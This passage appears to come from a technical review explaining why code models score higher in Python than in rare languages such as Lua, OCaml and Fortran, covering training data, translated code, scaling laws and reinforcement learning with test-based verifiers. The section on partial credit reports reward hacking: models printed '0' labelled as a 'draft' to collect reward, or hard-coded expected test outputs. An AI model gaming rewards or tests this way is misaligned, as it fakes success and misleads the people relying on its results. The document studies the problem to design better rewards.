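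Python had the highest average score in *Multi-LCB*, although it is only the eighth largest language by volume of code and JavaScript has nearly five times as much. Volume alone therefore does not determine how well models write a language.

Cleaning the data removes most of JavaScript's lead in volume. Lozhkov and colleagues discarded files that looked machine-generated or had extremely long lines, which are common in JavaScript compressed for faster loading. After cleaning, they had 277 gigabytes of JavaScript and 191 of Python. They then cut Java and JavaScript to 200 gigabytes each to make the amounts of data for common languages more equal. StarCoder2-15B trained on about as much PHP (184 gigabytes) as Python.

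The counts for rare languages are less reliable. Between the first and second versions of The Stack, the amount of R code grew from 0.3 to 22.4 gigabytes, about 75-fold, while Python grew less than fourfold. For the second version, BigCode stopped identifying languages by file extension and began including files without a licence, so much of the added R code probably existed earlier but wasn't counted.

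### Why Python leads without having the most code

One plausible reason is that more Python code comes with explanations. Lozhkov and colleagues added 4.6 million Jupyter notebooks to their training data, keeping only those in Python. In these documents, programmers alternate between explaining a step and writing the code for it, so the text works much like an instruction followed by its answer, which is also the format of benchmark tasks. The team also added more than 10 billion tokens of questions and answers from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, and 1.6 billion tokens of documentation.

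Jiang and colleagues note that tutorials and online answers, like public code, are heavily skewed toward a few popular languages. The amount of such material doesn't depend only on how many people use a language. Go and Rust ranked 13th and 14th in a 2022 survey of programmers, but *Measuring The Impact Of Programming Language Distribution* (Orlanski, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) reports that Go had nearly twice as many Stack Overflow questions as Rust and far more public code.

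The amount of training code still matters to some extent. *Knowledge Transfer from High-Resource to Low-Resource Programming Languages for Code LLMs* (Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues, 2023) examined StarCoderBase-15B, BigCode's earlier model, whose training data are public. The model generally did better on MultiPL-E in languages with more training code, but the relationship is loose. The Stack's first version has about 64 gigabytes of Python and only 3.3 of Lua, yet the model scored 30.6% in Python and 26.6% in Lua. It scored 21.1% in Julia, which has 1.5 gigabytes, but just 6.9% in OCaml, which has about one. Julia resembles Python, while OCaml encourages a different style of programming, so a rare language may benefit from resembling a common one.

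### Giving rare languages a larger share of pre-training

Orlanski and colleagues trained models with 1, 2 and 4 billion parameters on 14 languages. They trained some models on the languages in their natural proportions. For the others, they used Unimax, which divides a fixed amount of training as evenly as possible between languages but never uses a file more than *N* times. The rarest languages get *N* passes through all their code, and the common languages share what is left. They tried every *N* from 1 to 4.

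The researchers classed the seven languages with the least code as low-resource: Dart, Lua, Rust, C#, R, Julia and Haskell. On HumanEval problems in these languages, they measured how often a model found a correct solution at least once in 100 attempts. Balancing the languages in the training data, rather than keeping their natural proportions, improved this score by 112% in the smallest model, 68% in the middle one and 19% in the largest. In the seven common languages, the score fell by 15%, 14% and 9%, respectively.

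This approach, known as up-sampling, roughly doubled the share of tests that programs in the rare languages passed, but the share remained low. With natural proportions, the programs passed an average of 5.1% of the tests for each problem. Setting *N* to 1 raised this to 9.5%, and setting it to 2 raised it only to 10.5%. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues describe the benefits as small.

With *N* at 1, the models never trained on the same file twice, so the improvement must have come from rare-language files they would have missed under natural proportions. A second pass added no new code and helped much less. Orlanski and colleagues conclude that, for writing code from descriptions, models benefit most from unique data. This supports the data hypothesis, but it also implies that the gains will stop once a model has trained on all the available code, as models trained on trillions of tokens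 may well have. It could also explain why the larger models gained less, since the largest trained on 100 billion tokens and the smallest on 20 billion, so even natural proportions gave the largest more of the rare code.

Balancing worked better for translation. When the 4-billion-parameter models translated difficult Python functions into other languages, balanced training improved their results by 51% in rare languages and 7% in common ones. Orlanski and colleagues suggest that writing a program from a description requires many examples of English next to code, but translation doesn't. Popular languages have more of these examples, so their suggestion fits the idea that explanations are part of Python's advantage.

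### Further training on human-written code

Developers can also train a finished model further on one rare language. Cassano and colleagues did this with StarCoderBase-1B, a smaller version of StarCoderBase, training it for three more passes through The Stack's code in Lua, OCaml and Scheme. They used Scheme to improve the model's performance in Racket, a closely related language, because The Stack's Racket data accidentally left out files with the usual Racket extension and was largely documentation.

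The extra passes barely improved performance in OCaml and Racket and made it worse in Lua. In a second experiment, with smaller samples and six passes, performance barely improved in Lua and OCaml and got worse in Racket. Yet BigCode had used about two extra passes through Python data to turn StarCoderBase into StarCoder, a Python specialist.

StarCoderBase had already seen these files in pre-training, so these experiments don't show that new OCaml code would be useless. StarCoder2-15B is a better test of new data because it has the same number of parameters but trained on a much larger collection. It scores 22.4% on the Racket portion of MultiPL-E, compared with 11.8% for StarCoderBase-15B. It also matches or beats DeepSeek-Coder-33B, a model twice its size, in D, Julia, Lua and Perl, but does worse at completing code in common languages. A plausible reason is that StarCoder2-15B trained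 on all 619 languages. The Racket comparison is flawed, however, because BigCode also added Racket programs to the training data that Cassano and colleagues had produced by another method, MultiPL-T.

### How MultiPL-T produces new code

MultiPL-T has a model translate Python functions into a rare language and uses tests to discard the bad translations. Cassano and colleagues applied it to Julia, Lua, OCaml, R and Racket in five steps:

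1. They collected 22.3 million Python functions from The Stack and kept those that had a written description, passed an automatic check for type errors, returned a value and showed no sign of being unfinished. They also removed solutions to common benchmark problems. This left about 432,000 functions.
2. StarCoder-15B wrote five sets of tests for each function. The researchers ran the tests on the original Python, dropped those that failed, and kept only functions whose remaining tests exercised at least 90% of the lines. About 133,000 functions survived.
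3. They translated the tests into the rare language with the rule-based software from MultiPL-E, which does not use a language model. A test that the software cannot translate causes an error instead of a plausible mistake.
4. StarCoderBase-15B made 50 attempts at translating each function, or 100 for OCaml, where it failed more often. The prompt contained the description, the opening line in the new language and the original Python code.
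5. The researchers ran every translation, kept those that passed all the tests, removed near-duplicates and fine-tuned models on the rest.

The tests also catch some bad Python examples. One function is described as counting the letter X, but its code counts Y. A model writing several tests will base some on the description and others on the code. Many of those tests then fail on the original Python, so the function is less likely to be kept.

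The resulting datasets ranged from 37,592 programs in R to 48,194 in Lua. Cassano and colleagues fine-tuned a separate model for each language and measured pass@1 on MultiPL-E. The table shows the percentage scores before and after fine-tuning. Code Llama is a family of coding models from Meta.

| Model | Lua | Julia | R | Racket | OCaml |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase-1B | 12.1 → 17.3 | 11.3 → 15.6 | 5.4 → 8.9 | 4.7 → 11.3 | 1.5 → 9.7 |
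| StarCoderBase-15B | 26.6 → 31.0 | 21.1 → 35.2 | 10.2 → 17.3 | 11.8 → 21.0 | 6.9 → 19.9 |
| Code Llama 34B | 38.1 → 43.9 | 31.8 → 43.5 | 18.2 → 25.5 | 15.9 → 29.1 | 18.3 → 27.4 |
| Code Llama 70B | 41.7 → 44.9 | 41.9 → 44.5 | 23.0 → 28.5 | 21.9 → 33.1 | 23.2 → 29.3 |

Every score improved. StarCoderBase-15B's score in Lua rose to match its original Python score of 30.6%, and its score in Julia rose above it. Fine-tuning closed about half of the gap with Python in OCaml and Racket, and about a third in R, so the weakest languages still scored below Python, even on short functions.

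The scores are probably somewhat too high. The researchers tested each model after every pass through the data and reported its best result. The training examples also have the same format as the benchmark, a single function with a description, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity with that format. To check, the researchers wrote 14 new problems that involved user-defined types, helper functions or outside libraries. StarCoderBase-15B improved from 28.4% to 41.3% in Racket but fell from 50.6% to 42.9% in OCaml. With only 14 problems, neither change is very reliable, though the OCaml result suggests the model had adapted too closely to the training format.

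Translated code can also read like Python. Two experienced Racket teachers graded programs for style without knowing which version of StarCoderBase-1B had written them. The average score fell slightly after fine-tuning, from 13.4 to 12.8 out of 15. This was partly because the model more often used loops where a Racket programmer would use recursion (a function calling itself).

### Why MultiPL-T also needs a verifier

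MultiPL-T's success doesn't clearly support the data hypothesis, because MultiPL-T used a verifier to select the training data it added. Code Llama 70B improved after training on programs that a much smaller model had written, and although no verifier scored Code Llama's own attempts, one had selected those programs. Keeping only the translations that pass is equivalent to training only on attempts that earn a reward of 1. GRPO also trains on failed attempts, and it samples new attempts as the model improves.

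Cassano and colleagues also tried generating data without tests. They showed StarCoderBase-15B five hand-written Racket functions and had it write five more. Four of the new functions had bugs, including one that was supposed to add up palindromic numbers but called a palindrome checker that didn't exist. Fine-tuning on Racket generated this way gave poor results, and a model that is bad at a language cannot supply its own training data unless something removes the mistakes.

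Filtering translations with tests may not account for all of MultiPL-T's advantage over human-written code. Its examples also always pair a description with a short, self-contained function, and they cover tasks from Python that OCaml programmers may seldom publish code for. Comparing a model fine-tuned on translations that passed the tests with one fine-tuned on the same number of unfiltered translations would show more directly how much the tests contribute.

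Like GRPO, the method also requires the model to succeed sometimes. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues report that the model produced a working translation for only about 30% of the functions in 50 or 100 attempts, and that harder problems would need far more attempts.

### Scaling laws for individual languages

A scaling law is an equation that predicts how a model's performance changes with its size and the amount of training data. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, fitted one for each of seven languages: Python, Java, JavaScript, TypeScript, C#, Go and Rust. They trained 420 small models, each on a single language, with between 0.1 and 3.1 billion parameters and between 2 and 64 billion tokens. The equation has the form

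*L*(*N*, *D*) = (*N*₀ / *N*)ᵃ + (*D*₀ / *D*)ᵇ + *L*∞

where *L* is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token in code it hasn't seen, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *N*₀ and *D*₀ are constants. The exponents *a* and *b* determine how quickly the loss falls as the model and the data grow, and *L*∞ is the loss that would remain however large both became.

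Python had the largest exponents, so it benefited most from bigger models and more data, while Rust's were noticeably smaller. The remaining loss was lowest in C#, followed by Java and Rust, which were about equal, then Go, TypeScript, JavaScript and Python. Yang and colleagues attribute this order to how strict the languages are. C# programmers have to declare types and follow standard conventions, which makes the next token easier to predict, whereas Python allows many ways of writing the same thing.

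They also fitted the equation to a mixture of all seven languages, with proportions based on these results. For this mixture, *a* was 0.22, *b* was 0.69 and *L*∞ was 0.20. Doubling the model's size therefore cuts the first term by about 14%, while doubling the data cuts the second by about 38%.

By this measure Python is the hardest of the seven languages, yet models solve more contest problems in Python than in any of the others. Predicting typical code is evidently different from writing correct programs. Much of a Rust or C# program consists of declarations and punctuation that a model can guess easily, which lowers the loss, but one wrong type can still stop the program from compiling.

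However, a shortage of Rust code is a less convincing explanation for weak Rust scores if Rust's loss levels off early. Yang and colleagues tested this by training two models with 1.5 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens of code each. One received equal amounts of all seven languages, while the other received more Python and less of the languages whose loss had levelled off early, such as Rust. The second model scored higher on average on MultiPL-E, and its Rust scores held up despite the smaller share of Rust code.

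This doesn't settle what would happen in a truly rare language. Yang and colleagues did not test low-resource languages, which they list as a limitation. Even the smaller share of Rust they used was probably far more than the public supply. Its 50 billion tokens would take up at least 50 gigabytes, while StarCoder2-15B's training data included only 12.4 gigabytes of Rust. Much of the Rust may be translated, because Yang and colleagues describe their single-language data as a parallel corpus, in which programs in other languages correspond to programs in Python. Translated code could be more uniform, and so easier to predict, than code written by Rust programmers.

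*From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* also presents scaling laws for these seven languages and recommends training on several languages by default. Its scaling laws also use the same kind of equation, so it may not be independent evidence.

### Which languages help each other

When code in one language runs out, a developer can repeat it or add code in another language. Yang and colleagues compared these options by training models on 128 billion tokens each. Some models were trained on 64 billion tokens of one language twice, and others were trained on them once, along with 64 billion tokens of a second language. For six of the seven languages, adding any of the others lowered the loss more than repetition did.

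Python was the exception, because only Java lowered its loss, by 1.4%. Every other language raised it, by up to 2.7% for Rust. But adding Python to other languages lowered their loss, by 6.0% for Java, 5.5% for JavaScript, 4.8% for Go, 3.9% for Rust and 3.8% for C#. Training a model on a lot of Python therefore probably helps it with other languages too, which makes it harder to treat the amount of code in each language as a separate cause.

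The largest gain came from adding C# to Java, which lowered Java's loss by about 20%. Yang and colleagues credit the similarity of the two languages, but the gain is suspiciously large. With repetition alone, Java's loss was 0.903, higher than Python's at about 0.75, even though Java should be much easier to predict than Python according to the scaling laws. Java also improved by 6% or more with every other language. Something may have gone wrong in the baseline Java run, which would exaggerate all of these gains.

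Java complicates another of their results in the same way. They compared models trained on programs placed directly next to their translations with models trained on the same code in random order. For the 7-billion-parameter models, pairing raised the average MultiPL-E score across five languages from 32.5% to 33.8%. But Java's score rose from 14.6% to 32.3%, while Python's fell from 34.2% to 26.2%. Without Java, the average fell from 36.9% to 34.2%. Matching programs in different languages helped Wu and colleagues transfer the effects of reinforcement learning between languages, but these scores give little reason to think that placing such programs side by side in pre-training improves code generation in general.

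## Reinforcement learning in Lua, Julia, R, OCaml and Fortran

The checking hypothesis predicts that a model's score in a rare language will catch up with its Python score once developers train the model against a good verifier, and the data hypothesis predicts that it won't. Agnostics (Boruch-Gruszecki et al., ICLR 2026) directly tests these predictions. The researchers had small models attempt contest problems in one language at a time, ran every attempt, and rewarded the correct ones. They added no human-written code in the rare languages.

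### Rewriting tasks for any language

Many training tasks for code come with tests written in Python. The prime-number exercise described earlier began as an MBPP task that asked for a Python function called is_not_prime. Its tests called this function and checked its return value, so they worked only for Python.

Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues used the language model Qwen 3 32B to turn the task into the version given earlier, which requires a complete program that is tested only on the text it prints.

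The rewritten task must also specify details that a Python function leaves open, such as how many decimal places to print and whether to separate values with spaces or commas. Otherwise the verifier could reject a correct program for printing 0.5 instead of 0.5000. The researchers converted 776 of MBPP's 974 exercises this way, in less than an hour on two graphics processors.

Most of the training used 5,369 harder problems from Codeforces, which already specify text input and output. The set includes only problems with exactly one correct output for each input, because the verifier just compares text. A task such as "print any shortest route" would need a more complicated verifier.

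The benchmark built to measure the results, Ag-LiveCodeBench-X, uses the 499 LiveCodeBench problems that have text input and output. It shares no problems with the training set.

### Adding a language

To add a language, a developer writes a configuration file, typically four or five lines long. It contains the commands for installing the language and running a program, along with a prompt prefix, which is text that precedes every problem during training. The Lua prefix only specifies the version to use, while the R prefix also shows how to read input and specifies which command to print with.

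The untrained Qwen 3 4B almost never succeeded in OCaml or Fortran, so the researchers wrote longer prefixes for these languages. They had a model write several faulty programs, showed them to OpenAI's o3, a stronger model, and asked for advice only on misunderstandings of the language, not on the algorithms. For Fortran, o3 pointed out that arrays normally start at position 1, that the language pads text with blanks, and that programs have to include their own search code. Setting up each language took about an hour.

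The researchers left the prefix out when they ran the benchmark, so the scores measure what the models had learned. During training, though, the prefix gave the OCaml and Fortran models a stronger model's advice in addition to the reward. The Lua and Julia models had no such help.

### Running and scoring the attempts

The verifier extracts the program from the model's answer, compiles it if necessary, and runs it on each test input inside a container, an isolated environment with its own software and limits on memory and processing. Both compiling and running have time limits. The verifier also stops any program that prints more than five megabytes, because a faulty program can print tens of gigabytes in 30 seconds. It reuses containers because starting a new one takes about a hundred times as long as reusing one.

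The reward is all-or-nothing. The researchers used GRPO with 32 attempts per problem and went through the 5,369 problems once, for a total of about 172,000 attempts per language. In trials with Lua, 16 attempts per problem gave slightly lower scores. Using 64 attempts did about as well as 32, but training took around 20 hours instead of 12.

Large groups help when successes are rare. By the formula given earlier, a single correct attempt among 32 gets an advantage of about +5.57, and each of the 31 failures gets −0.18.

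### Results

The table shows pass@1 scores on Ag-LiveCodeBench-X, in per cent. The researchers trained a separate model for each language. The last two columns are for Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, two much larger models that did not receive this training.

| Language | Qwen 3 4B, before → after | Qwen 3 8B, before → after | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lua | 11 → 23 | 11 → 25 | 22 | 25 |
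| Julia | 10 → 22 | 9 → 25 | 26 | 22 |
| R | 10 → 15 | 9 → 19 | 17 | 13 |
| OCaml | 1 → 7 | 0 → 7 | 2 | 7 |
| Fortran | 0 → 15 | 0 → 17 | 1 | 3 |

Qwen 3 4B scores 34% in Python on the same problems. Training therefore closed about half of the gap with Python in Lua and Julia, somewhat less than half in Fortran, and about a fifth in R and OCaml. None of the five languages reached Python's score, so the strong form of the checking hypothesis fails here.

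The data hypothesis does not explain the scores after training either, because the amount of public code does not predict them. The Stack v2 contains five times as much Lua as Julia, yet the two ended with almost the same score. It also contains five times as much R as Fortran, and R started ten points ahead, but those two also ended level. OCaml gained much less than Fortran, possibly because its programming style is further from Python's.

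Small differences in the table mean little, because three training runs of Qwen 3 4B in Lua with the same settings scored 19.9%, 21.6% and 23.0%. The table shows the highest of these scores.

The models were also tested on MultiPL-E, which consists of short functions rather than complete programs. Qwen 3 4B's R score rose from 36% to 43%, and its Lua and Julia scores rose by about three points on average. These gains show that the models had learned more than how to read and print text. But the Lua and Julia gains are much smaller than the 12-point gains on contest problems, so handling input and output may account for a good part of the contest gains. The functions are also easier, and the model could already write most of them in Lua and Julia, which left less room for improvement.

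#### Other models

SmolLM3 3B, a small model from Hugging Face, improved from 1% to 8% in Lua, from 2% to 8% in Julia, and from 2% to 6% in R. Microsoft's Phi 4 Mini rose from 8% to 12% in Lua and from 5% to 12% in R. DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, an older model whose developers had not used reinforcement learning, gained between one and four points in each language. Phi's Julia score on the contest problems fell from 8.1% to 7.7%, although Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues write that all three models improved in every language. Its Julia score on MultiPL-E rose from 39% to 43%.

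Two other small models, Qwen 3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B, did not improve. The researchers suggest that the problems were too hard for models this size. That would fit how GRPO works, since a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. But size can't be the whole explanation, because SmolLM3 is no larger than Llama 3.2 3B and improved from a starting score of 1%.

Training Qwen 3 4B on the rewritten MBPP exercises, which are easier, helped less. The model reached only 15% in Lua and Julia, and its R score fell from 10% to 9%.

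#### Effects on other languages

Training in one rare language sometimes lowered a model's score in another. After training in Lua, Qwen 3 4B's score fell from 10% to 6.6% in Julia and from 10% to 3% in R. Training in Julia cut its R score to 3.9%. Qwen 3 8B showed smaller losses of the same kind. The researchers say that training in one language did not lower performance in others, but their figures support this only for Python, where Qwen 3 4B's score changed by less than three points in either direction.

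By contrast, DeepSeek Coder's Julia score rose from 4.8% to 8.6% after training in Lua, nearly as much as after training in Julia itself. Transfer between languages evidently depends on the model. The Qwen results agree with Wu and colleagues' finding that rewarding a model in one language often does little to improve it in another. Making a single model good at all five languages would probably require training it on all five together, which Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues did not try.

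### How Fortran improved from almost nothing

To see how often the untrained model succeeded in Fortran, the researchers had Qwen 3 4B attempt the training problems as many times as it had during training. It wrote 158 correct programs, a success rate of 0.09%. If every problem were equally hard, the chance of at least one success in a group of 32 would be

1 − (1 − 0.0009)³² ≈ 0.028

or 2.8%. At that rate, GRPO would learn nothing from about 97 groups in every hundred. The researchers processed four problems at a time, so only about one batch in nine would contain a success. This fits their record of the training, in which the Fortran model earned no reward at all for the first several steps.

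The actual proportion of useful groups at the start was probably even lower. Problems differ in difficulty, so the 158 successes likely came mostly from the easiest ones, with several in the same group.

During training, the model wrote 11,400 correct programs, 72 times as many. This is probably because a correct Fortran program for one problem contains code that other Fortran programs also need, such as code to declare variables, read a list of numbers and print a result. Training makes the model more likely to write these passages, which helps it solve unrelated problems too, and each new correct program gives it more code to reinforce. Each problem appeared only once, so the model can't have improved by memorizing answers.

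Reinforcement learning can thus work from an extremely low starting success rate, provided that it isn't zero. A model that scores near 1% should learn slowly with groups of eight attempts, based on the earlier arithmetic, and the Fortran model started at about 0.1%. Larger groups helped, and the prompt prefix presumably did too.

### Copying a stronger model, or keeping only what works

Qwen 3 4B scored higher on Fortran after reinforcement learning than after distillation, which means fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues paid $96 for solutions to 1,987 of the Codeforces problems from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, using its extended reasoning mode, and fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B on them. The fine-tuned model scored 3% on the benchmark after one and two passes through the solutions, and 2% after three. With reinforcement learning, the same model scored 15%,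 above Claude Sonnet 4's 12%.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to distillation. A teacher that solves 12% of similar problems probably gets most of the training problems wrong too, and the researchers don't mention removing its incorrect programs, so the student may have learned mainly from mistakes. The experiment shows that copying a weak teacher works badly, but distillation might have done much better with filtered solutions or a teacher that was good at Fortran.

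Another alternative is rejection sampling, in which developers fine-tune a model only on attempts that pass the tests. MultiPL-T used this approach, but its model had the easier task of translating existing Python code. On the Codeforces problems, Qwen 3 4B would have supplied only 158 Fortran programs before reinforcement learning. The researchers conclude that rejection sampling would be too expensive, but they didn't fine-tune a model on those programs and test it. They also didn't try several rounds of rejection sampling, each using the model improved by the previous round, which could produce the same snowball effect as GRPO.

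Feedback from the compiler can make filtering much more productive. In *Selective Left-Shift*, Samaraweera, Supun and Perera (2026) trained Qwen 3 8B in Julia and in Ballerina, a language their employer, WSO2, created for connecting online services. When a program failed, they showed the model either the error message or one test with the expected and actual output, and let it try again. In one example, its Julia program for adding up a number's digits failed all four tests, including one with a negative number. After seeing the feedback, the model wrote a correct version.

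The researchers fine-tuned the model only on programs that passed every test. They report that this step alone roughly matched the best earlier results, which for Julia came from Agnostics. They then applied GRPO to problems of suitable difficulty and reached 39.2% in Julia on Ag-LiveCodeBench-X, compared with 25% for the Agnostics version of the same model. They report that their method cost a sixth as much as the earlier one.

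That is higher than the 33.5% that Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues measured for the untrained Qwen 3 8B in Python. By this measure, a rare language has overtaken Python, as the checking hypothesis predicts. But the two scores come from different teams, whose prompts and settings may have differed, and the Python model didn't get the same extra training. A fair test would train the model equally in both languages.

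The Ballerina model scored 49.7% on a version of MultiPL-E that Samaraweera and colleagues made for the language. They report a gain of 45.3 points, which implies that the model scored 4.4% before this training. They describe it as having had effectively no knowledge of Ballerina at that point, but it could already solve a few problems, perhaps because its earlier training included a little Ballerina code or similar languages.

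These results suggest that the verifier matters more than the training algorithm. Fine-tuning on programs that had passed their tests improved the Julia model about as much as GRPO improved the Agnostics model. The distillation without such a check achieved very little.

### Which mistakes disappeared

Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also compared the errors in OCaml programs before and after training. They took five programs from each model for each of 100 benchmark problems and had Claude Sonnet 4 label the mistakes, with several labels allowed per program. The share of programs with syntax errors fell from 55% to 35%, and the share that misused built-in functions or called ones that don't exist fell from 60% to 32%. The share with flawed logic rose from 18% to 25%.

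The rise may reflect mistakes that were previously hidden, rather than the model becoming worse at algorithms. It is hard to tell whether a program's underlying method is right when the code is full of invented functions, and mistakes in the method become visible once those errors are gone. The same pattern appeared in the other four languages.

The percentages are approximate, since the model that assigned the labels can solve just 6% of these problems in OCaml. But the pattern supports the view that the training mainly improved the trained model's command of the language. If so, Agnostics could at best raise the model's performance in a rare language to the level of its general problem-solving ability, which its Python score roughly indicates.

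### Why partial credit backfired

An all-or-nothing reward wastes most of the early attempts, so the researchers tried giving partial credit to Lua programs that were nearly right. A program that ran without crashing but printed a wrong answer earned 0.2, and a correct program still earned 1.

The model learned to earn the 0.2 reward without solving the problem. It often labeled its answer a "draft" and wrote a program that ignored the problem and just printed something like "0". In two runs, it solved 13% and 16% of the held-out Codeforces problems, compared with 25% for the model trained with the all-or-nothing reward. The difference was smaller on Ag-LiveCodeBench-X, where the two runs scored 18.6% and 20.2%. The second score is within the range of the ordinary Lua runs.

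When the reward depended only on the tests shown in the problem, models wrote the expected answers into their code.

A partial reward as low as 0.2 gives less protection than it seems to, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which removes their scale. Suppose that none of the 32 attempts is correct, but half run and half crash. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.1, so the programs that run get an advantage of +1 and those that crash get −1. The result would be the same if the partial reward were 0.02. In a group without a correct program, printing "0" earns as much reward as any other attempt, and it is much easier than solving the problem.

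#### Giving credit for difficult tests

A less crude method rewards a program for the share of tests it passes. In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that this too can do worse than an all-or-nothing reward. They trained Qwen 3 8B and gave it up to four attempts at each problem, using the test results from each attempt to guide the next. The model solved 31.6% of a set of Codeforces problems when trained with the all-or-nothing reward and 29.4% when rewarded for the share of tests passed.

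They blame the large number of easy tests. In 53% of the problems in their data, more than 90% of the tests were so easy that over 80% of the untrained model's attempts passed each one.

If a problem has ten tests, and 90% of attempts pass each of the first nine but only 10% pass the last, the average attempt scores 0.82. A program that passes only the nine easy tests scores 0.9, so training reinforces it even though it has made no progress on the hard part. A program that passes the hard test but fails three easy ones scores 0.7, so training discourages it.

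Their method, VeRPO, gives each test a weight of

*w* = exp(−*αρ*) / (*N* + *δ*)

where *ρ* is the share of attempts that pass the test, *N* is roughly the number of tests of similar difficulty, *α* controls how strongly the method favours hard tests, and *δ* is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In the example, with *α* set to 1, each easy test is worth about 0.045 and the hard one about 0.90. The average attempt now scores 0.46. The program that passes only the easy tests scores 0.41 and the one that passes the hard test scores 1.18, so training now favours the second. VeRPO also keeps a separate reward for passing every test.

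With VeRPO, the model solved 40.4% of the Codeforces problems. Across six benchmarks, VeRPO beat the all-or-nothing reward by a smaller average margin of 3.1 points, and by 1.3 points when the model had a single attempt. Wang and colleagues also chose not to divide by the standard deviation, and adding that step back lowered the Codeforces score to 38.1%.

VeRPO makes it harder for trivial programs to get reward, because it gives little weight to tests that the answer "0" would often pass. But it wouldn't have helped much with Fortran at the start, because programs that don't compile pass no tests, so a group of them would still get no reward.

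Samaraweera and colleagues deal with this by first fine-tuning the model on correct programs. They then give partial credit during GRPO, but discard every group in which no attempt gets full marks, so the model gains nothing from printing "0" when all its attempts fail. The drawback is that these are also the groups in which partial credit would have supplied a signal that the all-or-nothing reward lacks.

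### Did the model learn Fortran or already know it?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can give a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. If the second view is right, reinforcement learning could not help with a language that was missing from the pre-training data.

In 2025, Yue and colleagues made an influential case for the second view using pass@k, which extends the pass@10 measure to any number of attempts *k*. Reinforcement learning raised the score for a single attempt, but with many attempts the original model did as well or better. This suggests that the training made the model more likely to give answers it could already find. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for the same conclusion, which is that a method that learns from a model's own correct answers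 can't improve a model that produces none. In the studies it reviews, distillation from a stronger model did raise pass@k, apparently because it added new knowledge.

*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports this view. It finds that, in arithmetic, RLVR changed how likely a model was to give each answer, but not how the model internally represented errors in its reasoning.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng et al., 2026) disputes what the pass@k results show. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts and its true success rate is 1/8, the chance that it would fail 256 times in a row is (7/8)²⁵⁶, which is practically zero. More training on that problem can hardly raise its pass@256, but it can narrow the range of answers the model tries, which can lower pass@256 on other problems. Overall pass@256 may therefore fall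 even if the model has learned to solve some new problems.

After training on mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could solve some problems that it had failed 256 times before, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number. Training it only on problems it had failed eight times out of eight raised its pass@256 on difficult benchmarks above the original model's. This is possible because the training method scores a wrong answer as −1, which steers the model away from it, whereas GRPO ignores a group of answers that are all wrong.

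Even this doesn't prove that the ability was absent before, because a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will still fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time.

In Fortran, training more than doubled the number of problems the model could solve within 32 attempts. The untrained model wrote 158 correct programs, so it solved at most 158 different problems, or 2.9% of the total. The trained model wrote 11,400 correct programs with 32 attempts at each problem, so it solved at least 357 problems, or 6.6%. The untrained model might still catch up if given thousands of attempts, but Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues report only pass@1 on the benchmark.

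*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two positions. It argues that reinforcement learning improves simple steps that a model can already manage some of the time, and that the model can then combine them into solutions it could not produce before. To take an example with invented numbers, if a Fortran program requires 20 decisions about the language and the model gets each one right 70% of the time, all 20 will be right in only 0.08% of programs. If training raises the rate for each decision to 90%, that figure rises to 12%. The model could therefore go from almost complete failure to modest success without learning any new facts about Fortran.

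On this account, pre-training has to supply knowledge of the language and the algorithms, and reinforcement learning makes the model reliable enough to combine them. Very little Fortran in the pre-training data seems to have been enough. The model also knew many of the algorithms before reinforcement learning, since it could already solve a third of the benchmark problems in Python. Any facts it lacked altogether would have to come from elsewhere, and the advice in the prompt prefix may have supplied some of them.

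### How far the results apply

Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues trained only models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. They expect the method to work on larger models but lacked the computing power to try. A larger model may already be better at Fortran, so it would start with more correct solutions to reinforce but have less room to improve.

The scores after training are also low. The best Fortran model still fails on five problems out of six, and the OCaml models fail on more than nine out of ten. The researchers turned off the models' reasoning modes, which lowers the scores. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, solved 6% of the Fortran problems without extended reasoning and 12% with it.

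Contest problems are easy to grade because a program either prints the right text or doesn't. A scientist who uses Fortran is more likely to need a change to a large existing program, which requires the model to understand other people's code and work with specialized libraries. The researchers say their sandbox could also handle programs that use files or a network, but none of their training tasks do.

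Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues describe Ag-LiveCodeBench-X as challenging for frontier models as of February 2026, which may not be true of models released since. The project's website has a leaderboard. The researchers have also published the trained models and datasets on Hugging Face under their group's account, nuprl, so other teams can repeat the experiments or add a language.

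## Fixing real software in languages other than Python

Contest problems require a short program written from scratch. Professional programmers more often change existing software, and researchers test this skill with tasks from public repositories, where projects keep their code and a record of every change. To check an attempt, a verifier first has to build someone else's software, which usually takes more work in other languages than in Python. If the checking hypothesis is right, this extra work should make AI worse at fixing software in those languages.

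### How a repository task works

On GitHub, users report a bug or ask for a feature by opening an issue. A programmer with a solution submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes that often includes new tests. SWE-bench established the format of basing benchmark tasks on pairs of issues and pull requests. Its 2,294 tasks all come from Python projects. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that people checked for clear descriptions and fair tests.

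A coding agent receives the text of the issue and a snapshot of the repository from before the fix. It reads files, runs commands, edits the code and submits its changes. The grader then checks that the new code passes two groups of tests: those that failed on the old code, which show whether the agent fixed the problem, and those that already passed, which show whether it broke anything else.

SWE-bench Multilingual applies this format to 300 tasks in C, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, TypeScript, PHP, Ruby and Rust. Kabir, who developed it with the SWE-bench team, ran the new tests on the old code and discarded a task if they already passed. Kabir then applied the project's own fix and confirmed that the tests passed.

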